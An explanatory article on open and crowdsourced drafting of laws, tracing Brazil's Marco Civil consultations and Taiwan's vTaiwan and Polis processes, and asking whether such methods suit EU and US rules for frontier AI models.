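# Open and crowdsourced drafting of laws, and whether it could work for frontier AI rules

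## What open drafting is and what rules for frontier AI contain

Open drafting means letting anyone read a law or rule and propose changes while drafters are still writing it. It is often combined with crowdsourcing, in which a public body asks an open group of volunteers for ideas, facts or wording, usually online. Governments took written comments on rules long before the web, but from about 2009 several put whole bills, and in one case a constitution, online while the wording could still change. The best-known cases are from Brazil, Taiwan, Finland and Iceland. Some of those drafts became law, and parliaments or ministries let others lapse.

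The wider family of practices is called CrowdLaw, a term from Beth Simone Noveck, who directed the GovLab, a research centre at New York University. In *Forging Smarter Cities through CrowdLaw*, Noveck (2018) distinguished it from opinion polling because CrowdLaw is linked to a formal decision and seeks expertise and ideas as well as opinions.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the developers that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2024 the European Union and a few US states have passed rules for them. Whether open drafting suits these rules depends a good deal on their content, which is an unusual mix of moral limits, engineering details, and information that should not be made public.

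### Where the public can enter, and how far

People outside government can take part in making a rule at four stages. They can set the agenda by bringing a problem to a parliament or ministry that had no plan to act on it. They can offer ideas after officials have agreed to address the problem but before they have chosen a remedy. They can change the text. And they can decide whether the text takes effect, through a vote or some other binding share in the decision.

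Noveck's scheme has five stages and continues past enactment to implementation and evaluation. She keeps the stages separate because each needs a different kind of information, which is true of any such list. A person who has suffered from a bad rule can describe the problem well but may have nothing useful to add on the wording of a clause. Noveck complained that many projects "jumble drafting with commenting". She thought the projects that improved lawmaking were those that fitted the needs of a single stage, but added that nobody had yet tested this properly.

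Few governments let the public decide. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reserves "co-governance" for arrangements that give people part of the decision-making authority, and offers participatory budgeting as a model. Most CrowdLaw projects give people much less power than that. In *CrowdLaw*, Capone and Noveck sorted 25 cases from around the world and found that 19 let people make proposals and 18 let them comment. Only six had a legal basis for the process, so in most cases officials could ignore the result without breaking any rule.

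Openness also comes in degrees. At the lowest, the drafters only publish the draft, and people can read it and lobby in the usual ways. A US "discussion draft", the text of a bill that its sponsors circulate for reactions before they introduce it, is slightly more open. At the middle degree, the drafters ask for comments but write the text themselves. At the highest, the public writes text, as on WikiLegis, a Brazilian tool that The GovLab's *CrowdLaw* describes, where citizens propose and edit the wording of bills. More openness does not guarantee more influence. A citizen who rewrites a clause on a site that no legislator reads has less influence than someone who comments on a US agency's proposed rule under the procedure known as notice and comment, because the agency must by law consider the commenter's objection.

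The main cases fall on this grid as follows. The Marco Civil and vTaiwan are placed as Noveck places them, and the Finnish initiatives as The GovLab's *Legislature 2.0* places them.

| Case | Where the public enters | How open the text is |
|---|---|---|
| Marco Civil, Brazil's internet bill of rights | Changing the text | The ministry takes comments on its draft |
| vTaiwan, online consultations in Taiwan | Defining the problem, offering ideas | Participants write recommendations; officials write the law |
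| Citizens' initiatives, Finland | Setting the agenda | Citizens write the proposal |
| Off-road traffic law, Finland | Offering ideas | The ministry collects problems and remedies before it drafts |
| Draft constitution of 2011, Iceland | Changing the text, then an advisory vote | The drafting council takes comments |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Changing the text | Expert drafters take comments on successive versions |
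| US agency rules on AI | Changing the text | The agency takes comments |
| Security-sensitive rules | Changing the text | Agencies take comments on the public part |
| US frontier AI bills of 2025 and 2026 | Changing the text, through legislators | Legislators publish the draft |

### What a rule for frontier AI is made of

Rules for frontier AI include those of the EU, California and Illinois. The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and colleagues wrote its safety chapter. Companies may show that they comply with the Act by signing the Code or in some other way. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, contains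 that state's rules. Illinois followed in July 2026 with an act that closely resembles California's and adds audits.

Each set of rules starts by defining whom it binds, based on the computing power used to train a model. Training takes an enormous number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations), and models trained with more of them have generally been more capable. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 51* of the AI Act, a model is presumed to be high-impact once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

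A computing threshold is easy to apply because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins. But Prović (2025), who works at the EU's AI Office, called the EU threshold a crude proxy in *From Code to Compliance*. The paper reported that the Code's drafters meant to reach 5 to 15 providers, while the threshold covered about 33 models. The gap is smaller than it looks, since one provider may have several models. The Commission can change the threshold. In California, a state department must review the definitions every year from 2027, with input from academics, industry and the open-source community, so the law gives outsiders a small role.

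Risk assessment comes next, and it requires defining which risks count. The California Legislature defined a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in one incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve one of a few things, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Under the EU Code, a company defines measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one its model has not yet reached, and adds a safety margin in case its tests have missed something. It may go ahead with the model only if it finds the risk acceptable.

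To place a model in a tier, the company has to test it. Signatories of the Code must use methods that are at least state of the art, and must include open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected behaviour. The Code's examples include red-teaming, in which testers attack the model as an adversary would; human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model's help; and "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which stand in for tests that would involve classified information.

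A separate group of provisions protects the model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who steals them can remove the model's safeguards and run it. Companies that sign the Code must name the kinds of attacker they intend to keep out, including insiders, and adopt security measures suited to those threats. The duty does not apply to a model weaker than one that people can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little from it.

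The Code and California law both set deadlines for reporting incidents. Under the Code, a company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. California generally allows 15 days, but only 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

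Audits are the newest element. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first US state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting on January 1, 2028. An official version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates the signed act bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer and bars developers from tying the fee to the result. It lets auditors see unredacted documents, but the developer may require them to read on its premises and may forbid copying and note-taking. According to DLA Piper (2026), a bipartisan federal discussion draft would have the government license the auditors.

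Finally, California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Regulators receive different amounts of information. Signatories of the Code must give the AI Office their frameworks and model reports in full, subject to national security law, while under the Illinois version, state officials receive the redacted audit report.

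Companies themselves write much of the operative content of these rules. California's law requires a developer to set thresholds for dangerous capability but lets the developer choose them. A large developer that then breaks its own framework faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Illinois auditor likewise checks a company against commitments the company drafted. Even a fully open process for drafting the statute could therefore leave the public with no say over the thresholds that matter most, unless the process also covered the frameworks.

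### Values, engineering and secrets

The tier for help with biological weapons in a company's framework raises three kinds of question. How much risk society should tolerate is a value judgement, on which a nurse or a farmer has as much standing as a virologist. Whether a given test reliably detects the capability is an engineering question. Which tasks would bring a novice closer to a weapon is a factual question with a sensitive answer. The three are hard to separate because the Code's tiers have to be measurable, and a tier precise enough to measure may reveal something about the tasks.

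The rest can be sorted in roughly the same way. It is a value judgement that 50 casualties make a catastrophe, that small companies deserve lighter duties, and that a death must be reported within ten days but a power cut within two. Prović notes that technical standards are full of such judgements, including what counts as a "systemic risk". The engineering questions are how well computing power tracks capability, how hard testers must push a model before they believe a low score, and how wide a safety margin should be. The sensitive facts are mostly in the documents that the rules require, such as test questions, security arrangements, and accounts of how somebody got round a safeguard. California exempts incident reports from its public records law because, according to its legislature, publishing them could endanger people or hinder those dealing with the incident.

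### Five questions for every case

Uptake is a change in the official text, or an official decision, that is traceable to a public contribution. A draft may receive thousands of comments without any uptake.

One question to ask about an open drafting process is whether the deciding body adopted the draft. That body is the parliament, ministry or agency with the power to adopt, alter or drop it, and it is often not the one that invited the public to take part.

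An adopted rule may not last. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and Skadden notes that Illinois passed its act despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws of this kind.

Self-selection and capture can both affect who gains influence over a rule. Self-selection means that people choose whether to take part, so participants may differ from the population as a whole. Capture means that regulated companies shape a rule to suit themselves rather than the public. In one form, information capture, companies control the facts that regulators need or file more technical material than anyone else can answer. Capture is hard to prove. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature first passed an audit requirement for AI developers, which was removed after months of negotiation "featuring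 heavy industry influence". Companies therefore had an opportunity to shape the law and presumably liked the result, but calling this capture would also require evidence that the public lost by the change.

Leakage occurs when a drafting process releases information that would help someone cause serious harm. A common protection is a restricted annex, a part of the rule or its supporting evidence that only authorised people may read.

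None of the five covers the quality of the law. Capone and Noveck looked for institutions that routinely compare laws made with public input to laws made without it, and found none.

### The main arguments

The oldest argument for open drafting is that knowledge is dispersed. Noveck argues that even the most capable officials lack some of the expertise a complex problem demands, and that residents and outside specialists often have it. For AI, *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* also makes an argument from legitimacy, that everyone should have a part in governing the technology because everyone will feel its effects. Open drafting may also expose whose interests shape a text, because outsiders who can compare successive public versions can see which clauses were removed and ask who wanted the change.

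However, participants in open drafting select themselves, and AI developers have the most time and motive to comment on rules for AI developers. Technical difficulty makes this self-selection worse. Noveck concedes that drafting demands more commitment and knowledge than any other stage, and leaves open whether involving the public in it is worthwhile at all. Prović adds the risk of tokenism, where officials include people for show.

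Rulemaking with public comment can also be slow. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a US air-quality standard for which changing one number took three years and drew 700,000 comments. Accumulated procedure and the threat of lawsuits also contributed to the delay, but a frontier AI rule that took as long would arrive several generations of models late. The EU's drafters finished their Code in eleven months, with more than 1,000 participants.

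The last objection is security. An argument about exactly which weapons questions a model should fail to answer might teach someone how to do harm, a risk that seldom arose in older cases, such as arguments about internet privacy.

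## Brazil's internet bill of rights, the Marco Civil

The Marco Civil da Internet ("civil framework for the internet") was the first bill that Brazil's federal government drafted in the open. It protects privacy and free expression online, requires telecom companies to carry all traffic on equal terms, and defines when a website is liable for what its users post. The Ministry of Justice took comments on it in 2009 and 2010. Congress passed it in 2014, after nearly three years in which the public had much less say than lobbyists and party leaders.

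### Two rounds of comments

Campaigners wanted a civil law for the internet because they feared a cybercrime bill that had been in Congress since 1999. By 2007 people knew the bill by the name of Eduardo Azeredo, the senator who had amended it. According to *Notes on the creation and impacts of Brazil's Internet Bill of Rights* (Souza, Steibel and Lemos, 2017), it would have allowed up to four years in prison for unlocking a mobile phone or moving songs from a CD to another device. Participedia's *Marco Civil da Internet in Brazil* adds that it would have required internet users to identify themselves before going online. Critics called the bill "Digital AI-5", after a notorious decree of the military dictatorship, and 150,000 people signed a petition against it.

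In a May 2007 newspaper article, Lemos proposed a civil framework instead. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva took up the idea in 2009, and the Ministry of Justice ran the consultation with a research centre at the Getulio Vargas Foundation's law school in Rio de Janeiro. The ministry also invited outside experts, including some of the three people who wrote the 2017 article, so that article is an insiders' account.

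The consultation took place on a blog that belonged to a Ministry of Culture site. Anyone could read it, and anyone who registered a username could comment and reply to others. The first round ran from October 29 to December 17, 2009, and presented principles on users' rights, companies' responsibilities and public policy, with no legal text. The ministry's staff and the experts then read the comments and wrote a draft bill. In the second round, from April 8 to May 30, 2010, people could comment on each article and suggest other wording.

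Researchers disagree on the number of comments. Bragatto, Sampaio and Nicolás (2015), in *A segunda fase da consulta do marco civil da internet*, give 686 for the first round and 1,141 for the second. Capone, Ituassu and colleagues (2022), in *O Marco Civil da Internet*, give 822 and 1,295. On either count, the two rounds drew about 2,000 comments in a country where some 80 million people were online by 2012. Araujo Monteiro Neto (2018), in *The Operation of Multistakeholderism in Brazilian Internet Governance*, reports that more than 20 institutions also sent statements in the second round.

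The organisers let readers vote comments up or down, but stopped trusting the ranking when they found that the earliest comments got the most votes simply because they had been there longest. They also found that the long, formal submissions came in only during the last days, so they extended the second round by a week to let others discuss them. Without the extension, the best-resourced participants would have had the last word, whether or not they had planned to.

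The ministry left electronic commerce and the management of internet addresses out of the discussion. Araujo Monteiro Neto writes that it did so partly to avoid sensitive topics that could halt the drafting.

### How one rule changed

The clearest case of drafters adopting public input concerns the removal of content. Under Article 20 of the April 2010 draft, a person who felt wronged by a post could notify the website directly. If the site did not remove the post within a reasonable time, it became liable for the damage. This resembled the "notice and take down" system in US copyright law, in which no judge is involved.

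In the sample that Bragatto and colleagues studied, 85 messages opposed the government's position on this article. Objectors argued that only a court should decide whether speech is unlawful, and that a private notice system would favour large companies because an ordinary user would rather delete a post than fight an expensive dispute. Others defended notices as quicker and cheaper than the courts, and some preferred the Canadian system, which gives the person who posted the material a chance to reply.

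The ministry replaced the article while the round was still open. Under the new wording, a site was liable only if it disobeyed a court order to remove the material. That rule went into the bill the government sent to Congress in August 2011 and became Article 19 of the law. The deputies added one exception, for copyright.

The comments probably helped cause the change, but they were not the only pressure. Souza and colleagues recall that opinion pieces in the main newspapers made the same objection at the time, so it is impossible to know what the ministry would have done if the objection had appeared only on the blog. Still, the sequence is unusually easy to follow because the old text, the objections, and the new text all became public within a few weeks of each other.

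Objections to Article 14 had little effect. The draft required internet providers to keep connection logs, the records of when each customer was online, for up to six months. In the sample, 47 messages opposed the government's position, mostly because the people who wrote them wanted no compulsory storage. The bill the ministry sent to Congress nevertheless required storage for a year. The police had an interest in the logs, which can help trace suspects. No group inside the government had a comparable interest in who should judge online speech, which may be why the public prevailed on that article but not on Article 14.

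### Who commented, and where their arguments went

Bragatto and colleagues analysed 363 comments from the second round, all on the articles that had drawn the most comments, so their results do not describe the whole round. Of the 83 participants in this sample, 15 wrote 63% of the messages on the topic. Similarly, 14 people wrote about two-thirds of the comments in the first round. Individuals sent 96% of the messages in the second-round sample, and companies, public bodies and civil society groups sent the rest.

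That does not mean ordinary citizens wrote the bill. An account in a person's own name does not reveal their employer, and Bragatto and colleagues concluded that only a specialised public had taken an interest, which they blamed on poor publicity. Participants with computing backgrounds mostly wanted to leave the internet alone, while lawyers wanted more detailed rules. The discussion itself was good. Nearly half the messages replied to another, about three-quarters gave reasons, and fewer than ten were rude, although nobody actively moderated the site.

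They also found that the bill wholly or partly reflected 49% of the comments. This is a generous measure of influence, because a third of the messages agreed with the government's draft and could count as reflected in the bill without having changed it.

To see what happened to the arguments afterwards, Capone and colleagues listed 322 distinct arguments from the comments and from 4,177 tweets about the consultation. They then looked for these in 575 news items and in every speech on the bill that they could find in Congress. The press had used 71% of the arguments, the Chamber of Deputies (the lower house) 30%, and the Senate 8%, though the Senate figure is based on only eight speeches. The researchers do not claim that the consultation caused any of this, and deputies would surely have thought of an argument such as "all traffic should be treated equally" without it. But the researchers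 found no press coverage of the subject from before the first round, so the consultation may have helped to put it on the agenda.

Their count by topic shows that deputies hardly mentioned content removal in their speeches, and senators did not mention it at all. This is surprising, because content removal was the topic on which the public had most plainly changed the text.

### Three years in Congress

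The government took over a year to send the bill to Congress. Dilma Rousseff, from Lula's party, became president in January 2011 and appointed new ministers of communications and culture. Participedia reports that this strengthened corporate interests inside the government. Nothing obliged the new ministers to send the bill on, and activists could do little but complain until Rousseff sent it in August 2011.

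In the Chamber, the bill went to a special committee. Its rapporteur, Alessandro Molon, the deputy in charge of revising the text, reopened the bill to the public. Participedia counts two hearings and six regional seminars in 2012, while Araujo Monteiro Neto counts more than 65 hearings, presumably because they counted different kinds of meeting. Molon also put the bill on WikiLegis, the Chamber's own drafting tool.

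Rossini's *Participação Política Virtual e Produção Legislativa* examined what the tool achieved up to August 2013. More than 12,300 people had joined the bill's page on the Chamber's site, but only 25 accounts wrote the 104 comments on the text, and one of those accounts belonged to the Ministry of Justice office that had run the original consultation. Fourteen people proposed new wording, in either 52 or 25 proposals (Rossini gives both figures). Molon's report attributed changes in four of the bill's 25 articles to contributions from the site, though one of these came from a group of bloggers with ties to a political party.

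The changes were modest. One added the "social purpose" of the network to the bill's founding principles, and another clarified which user records a court could order a company to hand over. A third, more important change, which specialists and Twitter users had also asked for, deleted a phrase that made the guarantee of network neutrality depend on further regulation.

Network neutrality is the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, whatever its content, origin or destination. Without it, a provider could sell a cheap package for text and a more expensive one for video, much like cable television. The telecom companies wanted that freedom, arguing that customers who used little data were subsidising those who used a lot, and that the national telecom regulator, ANATEL, already supervised their industry. The companies' allies proposed amendments, and Araujo Monteiro Neto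 cites research finding that the Chamber planned and then postponed a vote eight times in two years.

The companies' chief ally was Eduardo Cunha, the Chamber leader of the PMDB, the largest partner in Rousseff's coalition. Sanson (2014) describes a meeting where an industry representative briefed the party's deputies a few hours before a debate Cunha had called. Cunha argued there that equal treatment would force companies to invest more and so raise prices for users. The regulator stayed mostly silent, which some critics took for connivance. Araujo Monteiro Neto reviewed the records of 307 meetings of its governing board and found little discussion of the bill, but no evidence that the regulator was working with the industry.

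In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency had spied on Brazilian companies and officials, including Rousseff. She cancelled a state visit to Washington, as Price, Lemos and colleagues recount in *Stakes are High* (2014). In September she declared the bill urgent, which gave each house 45 days to vote on it before other bills were held up. Very little in the bill concerned espionage, as Souza and colleagues point out, but the government needed a response and the bill was already written.

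The urgency led to new clauses that the 2010 consultation had not considered. The government took several privacy provisions from a separate draft law on data protection, without some of the exceptions that made them workable. It also proposed that foreign companies store Brazilians' data in Brazil. King (2014), in *Halftime for the Brazilian press*, called this the bill's most problematic provision, and Google also opposed it. The government dropped it before the vote. BNamericas' *Brazil's lower house approves civil internet bill* reports that a new article replaced it, applying Brazilian law wherever the data is kept.

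By then the PMDB was using the bill as leverage in a quarrel over ministerial posts, according to Index on Censorship, a free-speech organisation. Campaigners quoted by Sanson (2014) a week after the first post said the government had won back most of its coalition with a cabinet reshuffle, jobs in public agencies, and money for deputies' local projects. The Chamber passed the bill almost unanimously on March 25, 2014, only a few weeks after Cunha had said he saw no sign of it proceeding, according to LatinNews' *Brazil PMDB backs down over internet law*. The Senate approved it on April 22, and Rousseff signed it the next day at an international conference on internet governance in São Paulo.

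The lobbies won some concessions. Telecom companies got a clause protecting new business models that respect the law's other principles. The law also left the permitted exceptions to neutrality to a presidential decree, which brought back, in another form, the dependence on further regulation that WikiLegis users had helped to delete. Copyright holders, who disliked the court-order rule, won an exemption from it until Congress reformed copyright law. But the duty to treat traffic equally survived, with exceptions allowed only for technical necessity and emergency services. It is hard to say that the lobbies captured the outcome, at least on neutrality. Global Voices, a network of bloggers and activists, judged the protections strong despite the lobbying. The APC, an international association of internet campaigners, was pleased overall but had some concerns about the changes.

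Capone and colleagues think the consultation helped here, because it weakened the companies' position in opposing a text that citizens had helped to write. Souza and colleagues are less sure that deputies cared about the consultation. They say that Congress made relevant changes without properly explaining why its wording should replace the consultation's. In March 2014, the government's need for a law and its willingness to make concessions to get one probably mattered more than the consultation.

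### The decree, and a copyright bill that went nowhere

The decree on neutrality and data storage went through four consultations of its own, which are not included in the comment counts above. The Ministry of Justice held two, and ANATEL and the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, whose members come from government, business, academia and civil society, held one each. The ministry's first round opened in January 2015 and invited comments under the headings of neutrality, connection records, privacy and other topics.

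Rousseff issued the resulting Decree 8,771 in May 2016, days before the Senate suspended her for her impeachment trial. It allows companies to slow or block traffic only as an exception, to keep a service working properly, deal with a security incident, or serve emergency services. The steering committee sets guidelines and ANATEL supervises the companies. Leaving the exceptions to a decree, a concession that had worried some supporters of net neutrality in 2014, therefore did little harm to their cause. One reason may be that the decree was drafted as openly as the law and under the same government, whereas the next government could have written a different one.

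The Ministry of Culture held a similar consultation on copyright reform, starting a year after the Marco Civil's. It had already spent two years on public discussions in different cities, and it designed its website to avoid the Marco Civil's mistakes, but its bill never reached Congress. The Communication Initiative's *A Tale of Two Consultations*, a summary of a study by the Brazilian research centre InternetLab, attributes the difference in outcome mainly to political commitment inside the government and unity among the reform's supporters. Of the Brazilian cases, these two come closest to a controlled comparison, because the country, period and method were nearly the same and the copyright consultation was, if anything, better prepared. The reform probably lost its sponsor when the minister changed in 2011. Barros (2016), in *Os desafios das consultas públicas online*, recommends making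 consultations part of the formal decision-making procedure, which would at least have forced the new minister to respond.

### The 2025 ruling and the AI bill

Members of Congress began trying to rewrite the Marco Civil within two years. In 2016 a parliamentary inquiry into cybercrime proposed that sites remove, within 48 hours and without a new court order, any copy of material that a court had already found unlawful. Souza and colleagues note that the inquiry did not use the open methods of 2009. A 2019 bill would have tied social media accounts to users' tax numbers, which was close to the compulsory identification that had prompted the campaign.

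On June 26, 2025, the Supreme Federal Court held by eight votes to three that Article 19, the rule on content, was partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. Until Congress passes a new law, a platform that leaves up criminal or otherwise unlawful content after receiving a notice can be liable without a court order. Liability for defamation and similar offences against a person's honour still requires an order. For paid advertisements and networks of bots, the court presumes the platform liable even without a notice. Platforms must also act on their own initiative against the mass spread of the gravest material, such as child sexual abuse. The judges also adopted a version of the 2016 proposal on identical copies.

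The general rule is now close to the April 2010 draft that commenters had persuaded the ministry to abandon. The internet had changed a great deal in the eleven years that the commenters' version lasted, and the judges were thinking of platforms that rank and promote posts as well as host them. Self-selection may also have played a part, since people who join a ministry's blog to discuss internet law tend to worry about censorship, and people harmed by online abuse had less reason to take part.

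Brazil has drafted its AI bill, PL 2338/2023, less openly than the Marco Civil. The Chamber passed a short AI bill in 2021, but instead of voting on it, the Senate appointed a commission of legal experts in 2022 to write a fuller one. The commission held hearings and took written submissions, but the experts did the drafting, and there was no round of public comment on each article, as there had been in 2010. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced their text in May 2023, and a Senate committee held more hearings and revised it over the next year and a half.

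The Senate passed the bill on December 10, 2024. Days earlier, in a deal to secure the votes, the committee had removed social media recommendation algorithms from the list of high-risk systems, as the platforms had wanted. The bill then went to the Chamber, which set up a special committee in 2025 but had not voted on the bill by the end of that year.

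## Taiwan's vTaiwan consultations

vTaiwan is a consultation process that volunteers in Taiwan began building at the end of 2014, so that citizens, companies and officials could work out together how to regulate new technology. Its organisers brought the public in earlier than Brazil's Ministry of Justice had, before officials had drafted anything. Their best-known tool is Polis, a website that collects votes on short statements and looks for those that opposing camps both support. Ministries used vTaiwan for about two dozen questions, including how to regulate Uber, but they have made little use of it since 2018. The volunteers who still run it now spend much of their time on AI.

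### Origins and stages

In 2014 President Ma Ying-jeou's government tried to push through a trade agreement with China. Students and activists stopped it by occupying government buildings for more than three weeks, in a protest that became the Sunflower Movement. g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a loose community of programmers, designers, journalists and activists, played a leading part. *Civic Technology and Its Role in Digital Democracy* (Liu and Chiang, 2024) recounts that g0v formed in 2012 and first became known for making official budgets and records readable.

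Ma's government then asked the protesters for help in reaching young people. According to Participedia, the request came at a g0v hackathon in December 2014, where Jaclyn Tsai, a minister without portfolio, asked for volunteers to build a platform on which the whole nation could discuss policy. The volunteers modelled the platform on RegulationRoom, a Cornell University project, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. One of them was Audrey Tang, a programmer who had helped run the protesters' communications network and became digital minister in October 2016.

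g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* (2018) lists four stages: proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. Peter Cui, a vTaiwan contributor, explains them in the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *How Public Participation Can Improve AI Governance*, under slightly different names. At the proposal stage, the volunteers settle on an issue and work out whom it affects. At the opinion stage, they collect views from anyone who wants to give them, and look for the points on which people agree or clash most. They also ask the responsible authorities to respond. At the reflection stage, the people with most at stake meet to discuss the hardest points. At the legislation stage, the volunteers write up the results, which may become a draft regulation or only a report.

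*vTaiwan*, a 2018 study by Hsiao, Lin, Tang and colleagues, describes the process as a way to craft national legislation. But in a January 2020 interview with Noveck, transcribed by archive.tw, Tang said the organisers had deliberately left out developing solutions and passing them through parliament, because they did not want to compete with elected representatives. They aimed to get everyone to ask the same question, in the form "how might we?". Sometimes the answer was to do nothing, as when participants discussed cyberbullying and agreed that Taiwan did not need a law against it.

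### Uber

Uber's arrival in Taiwan had set off a fierce dispute with taxi drivers. In the summer of 2015, g0v opened a four-week Polis survey on whether UberX drivers, who used their own cars, should have to follow the same laws as taxis and rental companies. The survey page, *UberX 自用車載客*, asked people to begin each statement with "I feel" and explained that the aim was to find different groups and what they had in common, not to count how many people held each view. The organisers promised to ask the transport ministry for a response.

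Sources give different numbers of participants. g0v's page gives more than 4,000 and Shareable gives 3,000. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, most of whom worked for the company behind the software, give close to 2,000 in *Polis* (2021). They report that 100 participants wrote nearly 200 statements. The organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers directly and bought Facebook advertisements to reach people of both sexes and from different regions. Moderators then removed about half the statements as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, and the software dropped everyone who had voted fewer than seven times, leaving 1,238 people and 98 statements in the final analysis.

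Voters split into a group that supported Uber and a group about twice as large that opposed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018). Opponents complained of lax regulation and unfair competition, while supporters said that Uber's service was better and its drivers safer. But both sides wanted drivers to have liability insurance and wanted fair rules for everyone. Wording mattered a lot. Uber's opponents rejected a statement that taxi drivers had bad manners, but did not dispute that taxi service could be better. By the end, seven statements had almost universal approval. One called for the registration of private passenger vehicles, and another would have let a driver work for several fleets and platforms at once.

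These statements set the agenda for the reflection stage, a public meeting that the organisers streamed live on August 27, 2015. Tang brought the statements to talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts. Uber accepted them, and the government pledged to include them all in a new regulation. According to MIT Technology Review, the government later adopted rules along those lines. This is a clear case of a government using the public's statements, although officials wrote the rules.

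Uber also published its own analysis of the votes. On one statement about safety, 81% of people who had used the service agreed, compared with 34% of those who had not. The company concluded that it had to explain its safety measures better and that the government should write reasonable vetting and safety rules into a new law. The consensus evidently did not worry Uber much. This doesn't show that Uber had captured the process, since most of its opponents had backed the same seven statements, but it suggests that a statement can win approval from all sides because it leaves the expensive details undecided.

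### The alcohol bill

Taiwan's finance ministry decided in about 2011 to legalise online sales of alcohol. Merchants and shopping sites wanted this, but social groups feared that children would buy liquor, and four years of talks produced no agreement. In March 2016 the question went to vTaiwan, where about 450 people proposed solutions and voted on them. Within weeks they had recommended that only a few platforms and distributors be allowed to sell alcohol online, that buyers pay by credit card, and that they collect their purchases at a convenience store, where a clerk could check their age.

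The government put these ideas in a bill and sent it to parliament by late April. In May a new president, Tsai Ing-wen, took office, and her administration withdrew every bill still before parliament, including the alcohol bill, which was never reintroduced. Observers thought she wanted to set her agenda apart from her predecessor's.

As a consultation, this was at least as successful as the Uber case. It ended a four-year deadlock and produced proposals specific enough to draft from. But it failed because the politicians who had asked for the public's help were no longer in charge, and Brazil's copyright reform failed for the same kind of reason.

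### How Polis ranks statements

Colin Megill and a few friends in Seattle created Polis after the Occupy Wall Street and Arab Spring protests of 2011. Participants see one statement of up to 140 characters at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. Anyone can submit a new statement, but nobody can reply to one. Tang thinks this greatly reduces trolls' motivation.

Small and colleagues describe the calculation as starting from a table of votes, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Few people vote on everything, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, then reduces the many columns to the two dimensions along which people differ most. This places each person as a point on a map, near others who voted in a similar way. The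 software then sorts the points into two to five groups, choosing the number that gives the clearest separation.

It then looks for statements that every group supports. For each group, it estimates how likely a member is to agree with a statement, and it multiplies the estimates together:

**group-aware agreement = the product, over all groups, of (1 + agreements) / (2 + votes)**

Passes count as votes. The extra 1 and 2 stop a few early votes from producing an extreme figure. If only one member of a group has seen a statement, and that member agreed, the estimate is 2/3 instead of 1.

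Suppose 100 people vote on two statements, and the software puts 60 of them in one group and 40 in the other.

| Statement | Group of 60 | Group of 40 | People who agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 agree: 59/62 = 0.95 | 14 agree: 15/42 = 0.36 | 72 | 0.34 |
| B | 42 agree: 43/62 = 0.69 | 28 agree: 29/42 = 0.69 | 70 | 0.48 |

A simple count would rank A first, by 72 to 70. Polis ranks B first because 70% of each group agrees with it, while just over a third of the smaller group supports A.

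Small and colleagues chose this formula to protect minorities from a tyranny of the majority. But because a group's size does not affect its weight, a small group can sink almost anything. If 20 more people joined the example and voted alike, the software might well make them a third group. If only two of them agreed with B, its score would fall from 0.48 to 0.07, although 72 of the 120 participants would still support it. A company could do this by getting its employees to take part, provided they voted differently enough from everyone else to form their own group. Adding people to a large group that already agrees with the company would gain it very little.

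*Community by Design* (2025) describes the formula as useful but "largely ad hoc", and contrasts it with Community Notes, a rating system with a firmer statistical basis. There is some evidence that other methods do better. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) mentions a randomised trial by Venkat in which people felt better represented by a summary that used a method from voting theory than by one from Polis.

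The groups that Polis reports are less reliable than they look. Gelauff studied 119 Polis conversations and could not reproduce the reported groups from the published votes, because the software starts each new calculation from the result of the last one. When he regrouped participants from scratch using the final votes, the number of groups changed in 42 of the 112 conversations he could check. The software also looks for at least two groups, so it tends to divide even a public that mostly agrees. *Sorting a Public?*, an academic study of the Uber data, similarly found signs in the comments of more nuanced positions than a split into two camps allowed for.

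### What Polis cannot do

Polis cannot draft a law, so the drafting has to happen elsewhere. A statement such as "Private passenger vehicles should be registered" leaves open who keeps the register, what a driver must prove and what happens to those who do not comply. Neither participants nor organisers can edit a statement. To change one, organisers have to reject it and submit a new version. *Conversation Networks (2025)* treats the meetings before and after a Polis survey as equally vital, because people turn shared statements into policy recommendations in the later meetings.

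The software also cannot weigh evidence. It does not process language, so it treats false statements the same as true ones, and participants cannot reply to point out errors. The Uber survey showed how many people believed Uber was safe, not how often its drivers crashed. Similarly, a vote could not show whether a safety test for an AI model works.

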